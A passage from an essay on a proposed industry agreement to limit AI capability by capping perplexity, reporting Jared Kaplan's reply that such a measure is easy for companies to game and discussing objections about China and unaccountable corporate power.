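The proposal needs no world government, but it has the problems of any agreement without one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He thought limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks instead of by predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more powerful. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on a better measure.

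Thiel's objection about China applies here too, since Moonshot AI and Alibaba could keep training while the Americans waited. If the heads of a few companies decide among themselves how capable AI may become, they also hold the kind of power over everyone else that he warned about in 2018, and voters have no more say than they would under the regulator he fears.
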